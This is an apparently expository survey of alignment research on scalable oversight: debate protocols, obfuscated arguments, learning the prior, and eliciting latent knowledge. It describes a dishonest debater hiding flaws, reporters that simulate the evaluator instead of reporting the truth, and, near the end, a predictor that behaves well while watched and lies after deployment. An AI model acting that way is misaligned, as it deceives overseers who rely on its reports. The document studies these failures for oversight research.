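Irving describes a related trick that he calls "lie via normalization". Suppose a network gives each degree of the compass a 1% chance of being the direction tomorrow's wind comes from. In a debate about a 60-degree sector, its answers add up to 60%, which looks acceptable, but over the full circle they add up to an impossible 360%. An overseer could detect the error by asking about a random sample of directions and estimating the total. Irving had set out to argue that the best version of Christiano's scheme might be debate with cross-examination. By the end he didn't quite believe it, because a working scheme would have to include such a check and debate doesn't.

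### Debating the probability of Z

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, suggested that ordinary debate might be enough. In his example, one debater puts P(Z) at $10^{-30}$, with $10^{-13}$ for the first half of Z and $10^{-17}$ for the second half given the first. The other debater agrees about the first half but gives the second half $10^{-11}$, which puts P(Z) at $10^{-24}$. They keep splitting the part they disagree about until they reach a single sentence, such as "a husky is a type of dog". One of them then argues that the sentence has a probability of 0.99 and that nothing else in Z materially changes this.

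The arithmetic fully accounts for dependence, because every probability is conditional on other parts of the text. But Irving objected that the final question is how probable one sentence is given everything else in Z, so the judge can't settle it by looking at that sentence alone. Shah replied that the rest of Z is a large external resource that the debaters can quote, as in any other debate. Irving answered that neither of them knew what the transcripts would look like or whether a person could judge them. He took this as evidence that a suitable protocol might not exist, or would at least take work to find.

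Quoting works if a single passage elsewhere in Z makes the sentence doubtful. In the coin example, though, a debater would have to quote all 20 other claims to show that the last one is false. Comparing two versions of Z that differ by one sentence doesn't avoid the problem, because the ratio of their priors depends on how probable each sentence is given the rest of the text, which Irving thought the judge couldn't settle.

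Shah worried that if the judge relies on an assumption about small groups that isn't quite true, a sufficiently intelligent debater will eventually find a way to exploit it. He considered enlarging the groups as AI systems improve. Irving thought a fixed safety margin might be enough, and compared the problem to rounding errors in a computer. In a numerically stable calculation the errors have a proven limit, and even an arbitrarily intelligent opponent can't find an input that exceeds it. A similar proof for background models would help an overseer, but Irving and Shah didn't offer one. Irving also wasn't sure that Christiano's scheme would work at all.

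### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A debate that repeatedly splits a claim into parts works only if the honest debater can tell which part is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports that the obfuscated arguments problem often kept the honest debater from doing this when people debated physics problems.

The trick is easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false as far as anyone knows, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, the second assertion is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is not. The opponent knows that one of them is false but can't tell which. The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. Ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is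 false. Each has a 99.9% chance of being true, but the chance that they are all true is zero, as in the lottery.

The honest debater can only reply that each step has a small chance of being wrong. But a dishonest debater can make the same reply to a long and correct argument. A judge who checks one random step will always find it correct in the honest argument, and will find it correct 1,023 times out of 1,024 in the dishonest one.

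Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is known to have prime factors, although nobody has published them. A dishonest debater denies that it has any, and splits this denial into two claims, that there are no prime factors below some number X and that there are none above it. An opponent who could always tell which claim to challenge could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause problems in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor means little.

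They found no such giveaway in the physics arguments. Their honest arguments were also long, and two had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% certain to side with the honest debater. According to a reply under the post, they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The experiments therefore show that this team could build such arguments for the physics questions they studied, but not how often a strong AI debater would miss the flaw.

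Debating a prior would require even finer judgements. No judge will notice if a debater overstates the probability of each sentence by one part in 10,000, but over a million sentences these errors add 144 bits to Z's score.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be correct unless it has many flaws. They meant debate to check knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, and were considering approaches like learning the prior for knowledge that comes from patterns in data. This becomes circular when Z is large, because learning the prior then depends on debate to judge Z.

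### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reduces the problem by giving the two debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. If Alice has hidden an error so well that she can't find it either, she has no reliable way to show that any of Bob's probabilities is wrong, so Bob wins on average.

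The researchers prove that an honest prover can always win if she can split her claim into solvable subclaims in a stable way. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even if her argument is obfuscated or unstable, using only about as much computation as she does. The estimator, Bob, can win without knowing the truth, as long as the prover, Alice, can't distinguish his probabilities from it.

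An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims don't greatly change the probability of its conclusion. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims all being true, and Bob lowers the probability of each claim from 100% to 99%. The probability of the conclusion falls to about 0.00004 if the claims are independent, and could fall to zero if they aren't. If the conclusion instead needs any 900 of the 1,000 claims to be true, it keeps a probability of at least 90%. On average ten claims will be false, so the chance that more than a hundred are false is below 10%, however the claims depend on one another.

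The protocol rejects even correct arguments if they are unstable, because it can't distinguish them from incorrect ones. The researchers regard this as erring on the side of safety. Alice needs only one stable argument, and training should reward her for finding it. In their software example, she could provide so many tests of her code that no single test has to be conclusive.

This protocol seems poorly suited to the prior of a large Z. The claim that everything in Z is true is unstable, since one false sentence makes it false. A stable argument might support a weaker claim, such as that at most a tenth of the sentences are false. But the probability of that weaker claim is not P(Z), and using it in the score would no longer give a Bayesian posterior.

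The theorems also assume that the problem can be split recursively, and that both "yes" and "no" answers have proofs that a person could help to check. Their guarantee covers average performance over a distribution of questions, so the protocol can still fail on rare ones. Bob's strategy is built for a particular Alice, by repeatedly playing her against herself. The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

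### Making Z resemble the network

About a year after his original post, Christiano had become less hopeful about having a separate network generate Z. In a comment quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he says that Z will have to reflect something more like the structure of the network that ordinary training produces. Irving similarly thinks that "z-is-weights is a likely endpoint". If so, there may be no separate text to read, because the network's weights hold the background knowledge and the network produces statements only when asked.

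Barnes describes one way this might work in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. Z would be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". She imagines a blind person labelling photographs of dogs. If Z were only text, it would have to explain how to find edges and shapes from pixel values. With an annotated network, the person could read that the detectors for floppy ears and a fluffy coat are active. The text could then be much shorter, and the search could start from a network already trained on the labelled photographs.

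The human prior would help test whether the notes fit the network. If a snow detector can activate the supposed husky detector without any signal for ears, a tail or fur, the label "husky detector" is implausible. But a large network would need a great many notes, so judging them one at a time would bring back the problem of combining many separate judgements. Barnes also says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let a person understand a network well enough to use everything it has learned or to judge how plausible it is.

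She sees a similarity to microscope AI, a proposal in which people train a network, study it with interpretability tools and use what they learn without using the network directly. Her scheme would search for an understandable representation from the start instead of extracting one afterwards. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the two proposals may become the same if Z has to resemble the weights. It leaves open whether researchers should keep working on the prior of a large Z or concentrate on interpretability.

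Irving doubts that people can recover a network's whole structure in a form they can follow. He suggests that the overseer set aside the questions nobody can resolve and admit uncertainty about them. He hopes that enough questions would remain for the overseer's purposes. In a later comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, he added that some of what a network has learned is probably statistical, and that he doesn't see how anyone could explain this part to people without a simplifying assumption.

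### A new method with no record

A model with a good record may also design a new method that has no record. Suppose the rain forecaster f writes a program g to forecast rain on a mountain where nobody has measured rainfall. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano says that people outside the system would trust g because they trust f and f trusts g.

Christiano's alternative, in which the overseer first learns f's reasons and then judges g, assumes the overseer can already learn everything f knows. Judging g is then much like judging f, except that the overseer knows more. Christiano thinks this will probably succeed unless the overseer's method was closely tied to what it knew at the start. In principle, the overseer could repeat the process if g designed another program.

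The argument extends the overseer's understanding from f to g, so it can't help an overseer who doesn't yet understand f. It also works only if f chose g for reasons the overseer can follow. If f designed g from the principle that slopes force moist air upwards, the overseer can check that principle. But f may have chosen g because programs of that kind tended to work in training. The overseer would then need to look at f's record at designing forecasting programs, which could be short or nonexistent even if f has forecast rain well for years.

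The reasons may also be too long for the overseer to follow. In the same post, Christiano describes a method that makes predictions by finding a matrix with certain mathematical properties. He can give a kind of argument for why this should work, but he doubts that an overseer could rely on having one. The argument might be much harder to find than the method, and a version that people could understand might be much longer than the method. Other good methods may have no clear argument for them. Christiano therefore wants the overseer to infer from a method's past success that it works, but g has no past success.

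If there is time, the overseer can avoid much of this difficulty by testing g on a hundred new days on the mountain. Without a test, the overseer may rely on a long argument about why g should work. Christiano expressed his optimism about such cases before he worked with Barnes on obfuscated arguments.

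## Linking the model's internal states to facts in the world

Christiano's atom-by-atom simulation of a room doesn't mark which atoms belong to Alice or list what she believes. An overseer who wants to find out whether she has noticed Bob leaving needs a bridging hypothesis that translates atoms into facts about people.

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano proposes that HCH search through possible bridging hypotheses and judge each one as a Bayesian would, by its prior probability and by how well it explains what people already know about the room.

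### How a bridging hypothesis gains or loses probability

Suppose Alice and Bob play a guessing game. In each round, Alice watches Bob hide a marble under one of two cups, chosen at random. She then names a cup aloud. The overseer has an accurate simulation of the atoms in every round and a transcript of Alice's answers.

One bridging hypothesis picks out a pattern of atoms in Alice's simulated brain and translates it as "Alice believes the marble is under the left cup". Suppose this hypothesis takes 200 bits to write down and lets the overseer predict her answers with 95% accuracy, compared with 50% without it. Each round then adds 0.71 bits on average. The hypothesis makes up for its length after about 280 rounds, and another 28 rounds bring the odds to a million to one. (A real translation from atoms to beliefs would be enormously longer than 200 bits, and would need far more facts to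 support it.)

Christiano also expects evidence from constraints that people already know. Suppose the hypothesis identifies a second pattern as the belief that the marble is under the right cup. People rarely hold both beliefs at once. If the two patterns were independent and each appeared in half of the rounds, they would appear together in a quarter of them. If they never appear together in 100 rounds, the overseer gains $100\log_2(1/0.75)=41.5$ bits of evidence for the hypothesis without any record of what Alice said.

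The pattern might still represent what Alice is about to say rather than what she believes. If she has always answered sincerely, both translations give the transcript the same probability and satisfy the constraint. The overseer can tell them apart only with a round in which she bluffs, such as one where she sees the marble go under the right cup and says "left".

A bridging hypothesis can also make correct predictions without using the model's internal states. The simplest example is a table that lists Alice's answer for each round. The table takes one bit per round to specify and gains at most one bit per round, so it never produces a net gain. A less obvious example would be a "translation" of the rain forecaster's humidity number that ignores the number and calculates humidity from the weather report. It might match every balloon reading. To detect this, the overseer could scramble the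 forecaster's internal states and check whether the translation does just as well.

Christiano hopes that finding the right bridge won't be much harder than finding the physics was. If f has correctly answered historical questions about which cup Alice would name, it must already contain some procedure for getting from atoms to cups, and the overseer can start from that procedure. This reason for hope is weaker for questions that never came up in the record.

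### A matrix whose entries might be beliefs

Christiano's next example is a predictor that doesn't simulate anything. It keeps a list of yes-or-no properties X(0), X(1), X(2) and so on, where X(0) is the event it has to forecast, and it fills in a square table of numbers, the matrix A. Under the intended bridge, the entry A(i, j) is the probability that X(i) and X(j) are both true, so the diagonal entry A(i, i) is the probability of X(i) alone. Numbers with that meaning have to satisfy certain constraints:

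- If the context makes X(i) certain, the chance that X(i) and X(j) are both true is just the chance of X(j), so A(i, j) equals A(j, j).
- If X(k) is true whenever X(i) and X(j) both are, A(i, k) must be at least as large as A(i, j).
- For any numbers $a_i$, the sum $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jA(i,j)$ can't be negative, because it is the average of the square $(\sum_i a_iX(i))^2$. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite.

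The program chooses the matrix with the largest determinant among those that satisfy the constraints (Christiano maximizes the logarithm of the determinant, which selects the same matrix). It then outputs A(0, 0) as its forecast.

A small case shows why this might work. Let X(0) be rain tomorrow, with probability $p$, and let X(1) be a front arriving overnight, with probability $q$. Let $r$ be the probability of both, and let X(2) be something certain. Then

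$$A=\begin{pmatrix}p&r&p\\ r&q&q\\ p&q&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det A=p(1-p)\,q(1-q)-(r-pq)^2.$$

With no further information, the determinant is largest at $p=q=1/2$ and $r=1/4$, so rain and a front each have probability 1/2 and are independent. Adding the rule that a front always brings rain forces $r=q$, and the determinant becomes $q(p-q)(1-p)$. These three factors add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/3. The program therefore assigns probability 2/3 to rain and 1/3 to a front. These are sensible beliefs for someone who knows only the rule, which allows a front with rain, rain without a front, or neither.

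The record compares only the forecast of rain with what happened and doesn't include the number for the front. Christiano thinks a Bayesian could easily learn from such a record that the program makes good predictions. The hard part is working out what the program's other entries mean and whether to believe them.

Christiano expects the bare claim "this program predicts well" to have a low prior, which gives the Bayesian a reason to look for an explanation. In the program's code, the constraints are only inequalities between numbered entries. Suppose there are a thousand constraints and each takes ten bits to list, for a total of 10,000 bits. A 3,000-bit bridge specifying what the rows stand for could make the constraints follow from facts the overseer already knows, such as that fronts bring rain, which would save 7,000 bits. Christiano hopes that the bridge is simpler than the list exactly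 when people would believe, on reflection, that the matrix captures reality.

He then compares two explanations of the program's success:

- (a) If you take the constraints that the bridge implies and maximise the determinant, you get a matrix that makes good predictions.
- (b) Under the bridge, matrices with higher determinants describe the actual situation in the world.

Explanation (a) is about a procedure and implies nothing about how often fronts arrive. Explanation (b) is about the weather, so an overseer who accepts it should expect a front on about a third of such nights. The record is equally probable under both explanations, so the choice between them depends on their priors.

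Christiano hopes that (b) will win because it explains both why the program's optimisation respects the constraints on our beliefs and why it leads to good predictions. Without (b), the overseer needs a separate claim for each. If each separate claim takes 30 bits and (b) takes 40, then (b) is 20 bits shorter, which favours it by about a million to one. But if (b) takes 70 bits, the separate claims are 10 bits shorter in total, and the overseer has little reason to believe the number for the front. Christiano gives no such figures, and they would be hard to get because they depend on the language the overseer uses to write the claims.

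He calls the discussion "pretty speculative". It matches his intuitions about what good Bayesian reasoning should do, but he has no formal version of Bayesian reasoning that applies to this case. One obstacle is that an ideal Bayesian is already certain of every mathematical truth, including which matrix has the largest determinant. A real overseer has to discover such things by calculation, and the standard theory doesn't cover that kind of learning. He also allows that the evidence may leave the overseer unsure, with some probability on each explanation.

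### Notes on the parts of a network

People can at least read the matrix program's constraints. For a neural network, the notes in Barnes's annotated background model could link internal states to facts in the world. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, the search adjusts the weights and the notes together, and scores each pair by a human prior and likelihood, as it would score a text.

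Suppose a network trained on Barnes's photographs, where every husky stands on snow, contains a circuit that responds to white pixels in the lower half of the picture. When this circuit is active enough, the network outputs "husky". The circuit fits all the past labels whatever is written in its note, so those labels can't show that the note is wrong.

A note calling the circuit a "husky detector" is hard to believe, because a person can trace the connections into the circuit and find that they come only from parts that measure brightness. A note calling it a "snow detector" matches those connections, but then the connection from snow to the answer "husky" is hard to believe. If people give either arrangement a prior of one in a million, the network loses about 20 bits with either note. A network that identifies a husky from pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat can score much higher with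 accurate notes, even if it fits the labels no better.

The check is only as reliable as the notes on the lower-level parts. The person therefore has to test the "pointed ears" note in the same way, then the notes on the edges and curves that feed into it, and so on down to the pixels. Barnes would let some parts remain black boxes. But if nobody has traced a part's inputs, the only evidence for its note is when the part becomes active, and by that evidence the mislabelled snow detector's note would look correct on every training photograph.

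Barnes's closest example of such an annotated network is the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of several kinds of pictures for every significant neuron and layer in a set of image networks. The team that made it learned a lot about dog breeds by looking through it. Barnes thought it was too early to say whether such tools let a person use everything a network has learned.

### Whether behaviour determines beliefs

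A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* doubted that anyone can work out a program's beliefs from its outputs. The commenter had earlier argued that one can't in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even by assuming the simplest account is true, and saw the same problem with beliefs. If an agent isn't perfectly rational, an observer has to decide in advance how it is irrational, and would then be "prescribing beliefs" instead of discovering them.

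For example, suppose a chess program moves its queen to a square where the opponent can take it. The move alone doesn't show whether the program represented the possible capture. If its goal is to win, it presumably failed to represent the capture, but if its goal is to play like a beginner, it may have represented it accurately.

Christiano answered a similar question in the thread by saying that he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a system believes. His definition covers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a system. Someone could even say that an addition program has beliefs about which operations please God. He argues that such arbitrary beliefs are no harder for the overseer to match, because the program does nothing to make them accurate.

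*Nuances with ascription universality*, a follow-up post, takes up the question of which ways of ascribing beliefs should count.

Christiano's answer works for a definition, which can require the overseer to do well under every reading of the chess program. It doesn't help an overseer who has to act on one reading. If a model's internal states mean that the diamond is in the vault under one reading and that a thief has taken it under another, the overseer needs to know which reading to use.

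### Two reporters that give the same answers

The diamond example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. The report describes the SmartVault, a hypothetical building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. A learned predictor takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. Another part of the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

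Some of those actions could replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show a false picture. To predict the footage correctly in such a case, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The predictor therefore contains the information people need, but its output does not include it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of extracting that information.

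The obvious method is to add a reporter, an extra network component that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers can train it on simple scenarios where people are sure of the answer and hope it still answers correctly in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training might produce.

The direct translator maps the predictor's states to human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of these places contains that point.

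The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person would conclude from them. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a convincing fake, it answers that the diamond is safe.

If people label every training scenario correctly, both reporters fit every label. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so more labels of the same kind don't change the odds. Mistaken labels shift the odds towards the human simulator, because it predicts the mistakes. Suppose 10 labels out of 10,000 are wrong in a predictable way. The human simulator predicts all 10,000 labels, while the direct translator must allow for a 0.1% error rate, so the labels favour the human simulator by about 114 bits.

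Christiano and colleagues consider improving the training labels by having one person operate the vault, try to fool the others, and then label what happened. The operator might exploit a software vulnerability that the observers overlook, so a reporter that copied the observers would get the label wrong. But a reporter that simulated a person who checks every known vulnerability would fit the operator's labels and still miss tampering that relies on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training might find useful knowledge more efficiently than AI-assisted science can, and the reporter could then still simulate the best-informed people available.

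They also try to build a preference for the direct translator into training.

| What training rewards | Why this might favour the direct translator | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Short reporters | The translator only has to locate each concept in the predictor, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | The translator may get longer as the predictor grows, but the human model stays the same size |
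| Fast reporters | The translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made | Looking through a huge predictor could take longer than running a human model |
| Reporters that use the predictor's early states | The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft occurs | Once a thief has disabled the camera, it is already clear what people will believe |
| Reporters that work with few other predictors | Rearranging the predictor's states turns the translator's answers into nonsense | A simulator could check for this particular predictor and give nonsense for any other |
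| Consistent answers across similar scenarios | A simulator would report obvious tampering but not nearly identical tampering that people can't see | A more elaborate simulator could aim for answers that look consistent |

Rewarding short reporters amounts to giving bridges a prior based on description length. That prior favours the correct bridge only if human concepts are easy to locate in the predictor, and they could be hard to locate in a very large one. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about rewarding speed, because they couldn't rule out that a clever set of training questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

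*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* rejects a proposal once it can describe one plausible case in which the proposal fails. These cases show that training could produce a human simulator, but not how often it would. For the basic method, the paper says it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

They also thought people might recognise the correct bridge when they saw it. If aliens gave us the program that simulates our universe, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, even if working out its rules from scratch would have taken tens of thousands of years. They weren't satisfied with this, because they wanted to describe how people would tell that a bridge was correct. Christiano attempted such a description in his explanation (b).

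### A bridge in the Game of Life

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, which came out of a week's work with Christiano shortly before the ELK report, gives an example small enough to program. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead, and simple rules determine each cell's next state from its neighbours. The grid represents the real world. A person sees only the number of live cells in each block of 10⁷ by 10⁷ cells, as a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 blocks. The person thinks in terms of still life (stable regions), soup (regions that keep changing) and gliders (five-cell shapes that move diagonally).

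A trained program might learn the exact rules for individual cells. To determine whether a region is soup, it could examine the cells directly, or it could calculate the block counts that the person would see and draw the person's conclusion from them. The two methods disagree about a soup whose block counts stay steady, because the person would mistake it for still life.

The worry is that the indirect route, through the block counts, is simpler. The program already needs the exact rules to predict well and the person's concepts to interpret the questions. The indirect route adds very few bits to these, while the direct route also needs a definition of soup in terms of cells.

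Requiring consistency doesn't settle the matter. Let $s$ be the state of the grid, $C$ the bridge to the person's concepts, $P'$ the exact rules and $P$ the person's rough ones. A natural requirement is

$$P(C(s))=C(P'(s)).$$

Translating the grid now and then applying the person's rules should give the same result as running the grid forward and then translating it. A bridge that translates every grid as "empty" meets this requirement, since an empty grid stays empty. But the correct bridge may fail it when the grid contains a glider gun, a structure that keeps producing gliders. The person has no such concept and takes the gun for soup, so when a billion gliders come out, the correct translation describes something practically impossible under the person's rules. A constraint based on the overseer's understanding can therefore count against the correct bridge wherever that understanding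 is wrong.

Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* starts from a pattern in the data instead of a human concept. In its example, a model fills a large grid with 10% live cells, runs it for 1,000 steps and outputs what sensors on the grid detect. One combination of readings from sensors A and B is surprisingly common in the observations, and the model reproduces it. The paper proposes looking for an argument that explains why the model produces this combination so often. The argument should somehow reflect the fact that gliders travel from A to B, so whatever it refers to inside the model is a candidate for "glider". The human simulator has no obvious way to meet this requirement, because the argument has to explain the output in terms of the model's own workings.

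### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem of the two reporters using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect variables to the things they affect. Besides ordinary variables, a diagram contains an AI system's decision D and a score U that the system is trained to raise. An arrow from a variable to D means that the system can see that variable before it answers.

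The running example is a weather reporter, a system that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind together with a question, and gives an answer, D. Sunshine, Y, affects the measurements, but nobody measures it. Because the developers can't see Y, their score, U, can't depend on it directly, so the diagram has no arrow from Y to U. A change of conditions replaces the distribution of some variable. In a hotter country, the average temperature might be 20°C instead of 10°C.

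The definitions separate honesty from truthfulness. An answer $y$ is truthful if $Y=y$, and honest if $y$ is the most probable value according to the system's own model of the world, given what the system has observed. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When a linesman makes a mistake and the referee repeats it, the referee's call is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers are the same for a sufficiently capable system that sees enough to determine the right answer.

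They then add an evaluator E, who scores each answer according to the evaluator's own best guess. An evaluation simulator is a system that always gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct. (The ELK report's human simulator is one kind.) The main theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The evaluator is never wrong under the training conditions.
2. The evaluator is wrong under at least one other set of conditions.
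3. The training method is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it could return any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may return an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares the goal of giving the most probable value of Y with the goal of matching E. In training, exactly the same answers satisfy both. A system that always tries to match E therefore performs perfectly in training, and a method that favors neither goal may return it. When the evaluator is wrong, this system repeats the error.

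Friedl and colleagues illustrate this step with a system that checks computer code. Engineers label the training samples as correct or incorrect, and all their labels are right. After training, the system sees code with faults too subtle for the engineers to notice. A system that learned to detect faults and one that learned to predict the engineers' verdicts would have scored equally well in training, but they would give different answers on this code. The weather reporter could fail in the same way. Suppose its evaluator infers sunshine from temperature, which works where every warm day is sunny. In a hotter country with warm, overcast days, an evaluation simulator would report sunshine even if its other measurements clearly indicated cloud.

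A second theorem covers evaluators who already make errors in training that the system can learn to predict. In almost all environments where the system's answer affects only its score, every system that performs optimally is then an evaluation simulator.

Friedl and colleagues assume throughout that the system and the developers use the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so nothing has to be translated from, say, atoms into people. So even if an overseer had the correct translation for every concept, a system trained on correct answers might still not answer honestly.

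The theorem shows that no method that scores only behaviour, and is indifferent in this way, can guarantee an honest system. This is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests, because the proof gives no probability that training will go wrong and relies heavily on the assumption of indifference. If ordinary training happened to favour honest systems, the theorem wouldn't apply to it. In Bayesian terms, perfect training answers are equally likely under both kinds of system, so an overseer needs a prior or some other evidence to prefer one.

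A new instrument can provide other evidence. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, whose position astronomers had calculated from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. It remained a latent variable until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846, one degree from the calculated position. The weather reporter's developers could install a sunshine recorder and score answers about Y directly. But developers will probably never observe everything they want to ask about.

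Proper scoring rules, which reward forecasters for stating their real probabilities, don't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). They give a forecaster a reason to be honest if it wants a high score and somebody will check its forecasts. ELK is about the goals that training produces, and therefore about answers that nobody will ever score.

### Reading the model's activations

A training method that looks inside a system can treat two systems differently even when they behave alike. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to give feedback on honesty, but they don't test any. They cite work that tries to predict a language model's beliefs, including *Activation Oracles* (2025), which trains language models to explain activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes an input). They also warn that AI systems may not have beliefs that anyone can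 interpret.

A method trained on human labels to read a model's activations is itself a reporter. Inside the SmartVault's predictor, one quantity might track whether the diamond is there, and another might track whether people will think it is there. Both match the labels wherever people are right, so the training data still don't show which one the method found.

Friedl and colleagues recommend testing such methods on models with hidden knowledge. Developers could train a model on a fact, train it not to reveal that fact in its answers, and then check whether the method recovers it. Because the developers know the fact, they can verify the result, and success is evidence that the method detects more than the model's outputs reveal. It is less direct evidence that the method can find knowledge a model acquired without anyone planning it, because that knowledge may take a different form.

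For the rain forecaster, the overseer can send up weather balloons. On most days, a person could guess the humidity three kilometres up from ground readings, so those days do little to distinguish a translation that tracks the air from one that tracks people's guesses. The useful days are those when the ground readings are misleading. Suppose that on such days the first translation matches the balloon reading within tolerance 95% of the time and the second only 5% of the time. If the forecaster's number agrees with the balloon readings on five such days, the overseer gains 21 bits of evidence for the first translation. A number that tracks what a person with balloon data would conclude would also pass this test. To rule that out, the overseer would need days when the balloon is wrong and a better measurement is available.

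## Rival models with the same record

No number of balloon readings can separate two translations that match them all. The same is true of any two models $M_1$ and $M_2$ that give the record $D$ equal probability:

$$\begin{aligned}\frac{P(M_1\mid D)}{P(M_2\mid D)}&=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}\times\frac{P(D\mid M_1)}{P(D\mid M_2)}\\&=\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)},\quad\text{because }P(D\mid M_1)=P(D\mid M_2).\end{aligned}$$

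The posterior odds equal the prior odds, however long the record is.

A long record can still leave the overseer confident in $M_1$. Suppose $M_1$ has a prior of one in a thousand, $M_2$ has a prior of one in a million, and a coin-tosser has the rest. Once the record has ruled out the coin-tosser, $M_1$ has a posterior of 99.9% and $M_2$ has 0.1%. But the overseer favored $M_1$ over $M_2$ by a thousand to one before the first observation, and the record did not change that ratio.

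### Grue emeralds and a date

The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say 1 January 2040, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both give these observations a probability of 1, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined in 2040.

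Whether "grue" is more complicated than "green" depends on which words a language starts with. In English, the definition of "grue" mentions a date. Goodman defined a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before 2040 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green": a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2040, or bleen and not examined before then. Each hypothesis is a few dozen bits shorter in its own language. The limit on how much two languages can differ doesn't settle which hypothesis is simpler, because a translator between these two also takes a few dozen bits. The overseer therefore needs a reason to prefer one language. Goodman's reason was that people have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in none.

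A learned model has rivals like this too. Let M′ be a program that runs the rain forecaster M until some date and then reverses every forecast. Suppose the instruction to reverse takes 20 bits, and naming one of the next 10,000 days takes about 13. Each such program then has about $2^{-33}$ of M's prior. All 10,000 together have about one millionth of it, so an overseer who sets priors by description length can mostly ignore them. Each day that passes without a reversal also eliminates one of them.

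### A predictor with another aim

A reversal date is improbable because it is an arbitrary addition to a program that works without it. Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a more worrying rival that needs no such addition. Suppose developers train a network to predict videos. The network has a good model of the world and selects whichever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. During training, it infers that it will survive only if it predicts accurately, so it does. After deployment, it infers that false predictions would now lead to more paperclips, so it starts making them.

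An honest predictor with the same model of the world would have produced the same record. The likelihood ratio between the two is 1.

ARC also describes a predictor with no sinister aim. It tries to forecast what it will observe, but concludes that it is probably in a simulation built to influence predictors like itself. It might predict well in ordinary conditions, but at some crucial moment it could conclude that its simulators are about to introduce a deliberate error, and forecast that error.

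### Why training may favour the wrong rival

The overseer is judging the program that this training run returned, so the prior depends on how often training of this kind returns honest predictors and how often it returns something like a paperclip-maximising weather model. Most people would find such a model absurd, but the overseer can't simply use that opinion as the prior. Christiano had this problem in mind when he proposed learning the prior from people.

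His argument starts from universal priors, which are broad enough to include every hypothesis that a computer could use. A prior $P$ is universal if, for every computable prior $Q$, there is a constant $c>0$ such that $P(x)>c\,Q(x)$ for every possible record $x$. So $P$ does worse than $Q$ by at most $\log_2(1/c)$ bits in total. Any two universal priors lead to the same predictions given enough data, but the constant can matter a great deal when the record is limited.

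Suppose the prior uses a wasteful programming language in which programmers have to type every character ten times. A theory that takes 1,000 bits in a sensible language takes 10,000 in this one. A programmer could instead write an interpreter for the sensible language, which takes 2,000 bits rather than 200, and then add the theory in its 1,000-bit form. The total is 3,000 bits, so the prior favours this indirect version by 7,000 bits.

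Christiano thinks something similar happens with an ordinary programming language. Choosing a program at random is a poor way to form beliefs about the world, and an intelligent agent could do better just by thinking. For example, it could discard hypotheses under which it doesn't exist or nothing it does matters. If a short program can specify such an agent, the shortest good predictor may be an agent that works out what to predict. Many different aims would lead an agent to predict well while somebody is checking.

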